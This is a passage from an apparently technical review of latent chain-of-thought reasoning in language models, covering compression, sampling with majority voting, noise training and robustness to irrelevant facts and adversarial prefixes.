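With Llama, SLT shortened full-sentence chains by 58% with an average accuracy loss of 2.8 points, but 7 points on GSM8K. Bare equations did better, with a shorter chain and higher accuracy. More impressively, SLT also shortened the equations by 46%, with a loss of 2.6 points. With Qwen, SLT was about as accurate as TokenSkip and used seven fewer steps, but it did worse on GSM-Hard, where the numbers are large. These lengths exclude the drafting, which Xie and colleagues say adds negligible computation.

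Xie and colleagues also tested whether the choice of what to compress matters by using one trained compressor on Qwen's chains in two ways. Compressing random groups of two to five tokens cut accuracy on GSM-Hard from 54.7% to 17.3%, while leaving every number as text kept it at 51.8%. (The uncompressed model did slightly better here than in the table.) But the random version kept only about 30% of the chain's length, and the version that left numbers as text kept about 80% on this test set, so some of the 34-point gap must come from compressing less. A fairer control would compress random groups only until the chain was equally long.

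Without the gate, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K before reinforcement learning fell from 63.8% to 6.4%. Adding a similar gate to Latent-GRPO raised its average accuracy with Llama from 58.3% to 63.9% and shortened its chains from 13.7 positions to 11.9.

All these results are for unaltered questions. They fit the error-correction argument, but the compressor may just be bad at storing exact values, a weakness that Xie and colleagues acknowledge. In that case, a model would need to write out numbers even if it had no noise. Writing out numbers also wouldn't stop a model from choosing a wrong one. If "467" in an irrelevant prefix misled the model, it could write 467 with complete confidence.

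Tests of similar designs give some reason for optimism about robustness to internal noise. The model by Hwang and colleagues withstood noise better when it went through text at each step, but writing out the whole chain gives up much of the efficiency gain. SLT might keep more of that gain, though it may not be as robust.

### Running the model several times

A model with short latent chains could run several times with the compute needed for one written chain and take the most common answer. But Coconut and CODI normally produce the same vectors each time for the same question, so repeated runs would give the same answer. The simplest way to vary the runs is to add noise to the vectors, but according to *GTS* (2026), weak noise explores too few alternatives and strong noise disrupts the reasoning. Its method therefore trains a small sampler to choose the noise for each step and question,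 leaving the reasoning model unchanged.

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Thought Flow*, build the randomness into the model. (They are a different group from the Zou and colleagues who developed the noise theory.) At each step, the model predicts a mean and a spread for the next vector and draws the vector from that distribution. It also predicts the probability of stopping, so the number of vectors can vary with the question. Training aims to make the probability of each chain $\tau$ of $T$ vectors proportional to a reward:

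$$p^*(\tau \mid x, y) \propto V(\tau)\, e^{-0.03\,T}$$

A chain's quality score $V$ is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus a number between 0 and 1 that measures how likely the model considers the correct answer $y$ after that chain. If two chains lead to the right answer with equal confidence, but one uses three vectors and the other six, the shorter chain should be only 9% more likely ($e^{0.09} \approx 1.09$), so the model keeps both. A chain with a quality score of 1.9 should be 19 times as likely as an equally long one with a score of 0.1. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends instead to concentrate on a few of the highest-scoring chains.

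The model learns these proportions with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. After every vector, training calculates the reward the model would get by stopping there, and divides it by the probability of stopping to get the "flow" $F$ at that point. If $s_t$ is the state after $t$ vectors, $\pi_t$ the probability of stopping and $q$ the density of the next vector, the flows should satisfy

$$F(s_t)\,(1-\pi_t)\,q(z_{t+1} \mid s_t) = F(s_{t+1})$$

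The loss penalises violations of this rule over every stretch of the chain, so early vectors get their own training signal instead of only the signal from the final answer.

With Llama-3.2-1B, the method scored 37.1% on GSM8K using an average of 3.3 vectors, and 38.7% with ten runs. Its written-chain baseline scored 15.7%, but that model was prompted without being fine-tuned on the problems. The model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned to write bare equations is a better comparison. The table assumes that every answer takes two tokens and that the question is processed once for all runs.

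| Method | Runs | Positions in total | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain, bare equations | 1 | 27 | 52.8% |
| Latent Thought Flow | 1 | 5 | 37.1% |
| Latent Thought Flow | 5 | 27 | 38.1% |
| Latent Thought Flow | 10 | 54 | 38.7% |

Five latent runs take about as much computation as one written chain and score almost 15 points lower. They would still be faster, because a server can run them in parallel in the time of about five passes instead of 27. The two groups trained their models differently, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what latent reasoning loses.

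A stronger latent model would come closer. With Llama-3.2-1B, CODI was six points less accurate than its written-chain control, and three runs would cost only slightly more than one written chain. If each run is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, at least two of three are right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

At CODI's single-run accuracy of 55.6%, three runs would score 58.4%, which would close nearly half of the gap. But the calculation assumes that every problem is equally hard and that sampling doesn't lower CODI's accuracy. If CODI always solved the same 55.6% of problems and failed the rest, three runs would score the same as one.

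Voting therefore helps only if the runs make different mistakes. Ten runs of Latent Thought Flow scored only 1.6 points higher than one, which suggests that they mostly failed on the same problems. Zou, Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to a better chance of finding a good chain. This differs slightly from majority voting, but that chance would also rise much faster if the runs failed independently.

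Shared mistakes are an even greater problem when the question is misleading, because every run gets the same text. With an irrelevant fact added, CODI kept 64% of its correct GSM8K answers. A majority vote of three runs would raise that to 70%, close to plain Llama's 73%, if the fact misled each run independently, but would leave it at 64% if the fact misled all three on the same problems.

Voting could reduce accuracy against optimised prefixes, because when most runs give the adversary's chosen answer, a vote discards the few correct ones. CoLaR draws its vectors at random, but this randomness alone did not protect it from the optimised prefixes of Chen and colleagues. They did not test voting, which could also be used with models that write out their reasoning.

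### Training on noise and misleading questions

The most direct remedy would be to train a model on the disturbances it should withstand, and *LaDiR* comes closest to doing this. It first trains an encoder that turns written reasoning into latent vectors and a decoder that turns them back into text. During this training, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every component of the vectors, so that the decoder learns to recover the same text from slightly different vectors. It also replaces some of the encoder's input tokens to make the vectors less sensitive to typing errors and paraphrases.

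The designers chose that noise level because it gave the best performance on the final tasks, not because it made the model most robust. Both kinds of disturbance also apply to the written reasoning the encoder learns from. They may help the model tolerate imprecise vectors, but they don't teach it to ignore an irrelevant sentence in a question.

Some latent models resist ordinary damage to the question without such training. *CoLT* tested questions with spelling errors in 5% or 10% of their tokens, and questions with 10% or 20% of their tokens deleted. The latent model lost less accuracy than direct answers or a written chain in every condition. But a misspelt word doesn't point towards a wrong answer, and deleting key information can leave a question with no clear answer.

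As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published study that trains a latent-reasoning model on misleading questions and then measures its robustness. The standard approach, adversarial training, would look for the most damaging prefix $z$ for each training question $x$ and then adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to answer correctly anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z}\, \mathcal{L}_\theta(z, x, y)\Big]$$

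Here $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is the model's loss on the correct answer $y$. Short latent chains reduce the computation an adversary needs to search for prefixes, and they would also help a developer, who needs to find new prefixes throughout training. This search would still take many times more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, and a model trained on five-token prefixes might remain vulnerable to longer ones.

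A smaller experiment could target CODI's sensitivity to numbers by adding random irrelevant facts to its arithmetic training problems, then testing it with irrelevant facts it hasn't seen. The written-chain control would need the same altered problems. If both models then ignored irrelevant facts equally well, CODI's earlier weakness would seem to come more from its training problems than from compression.
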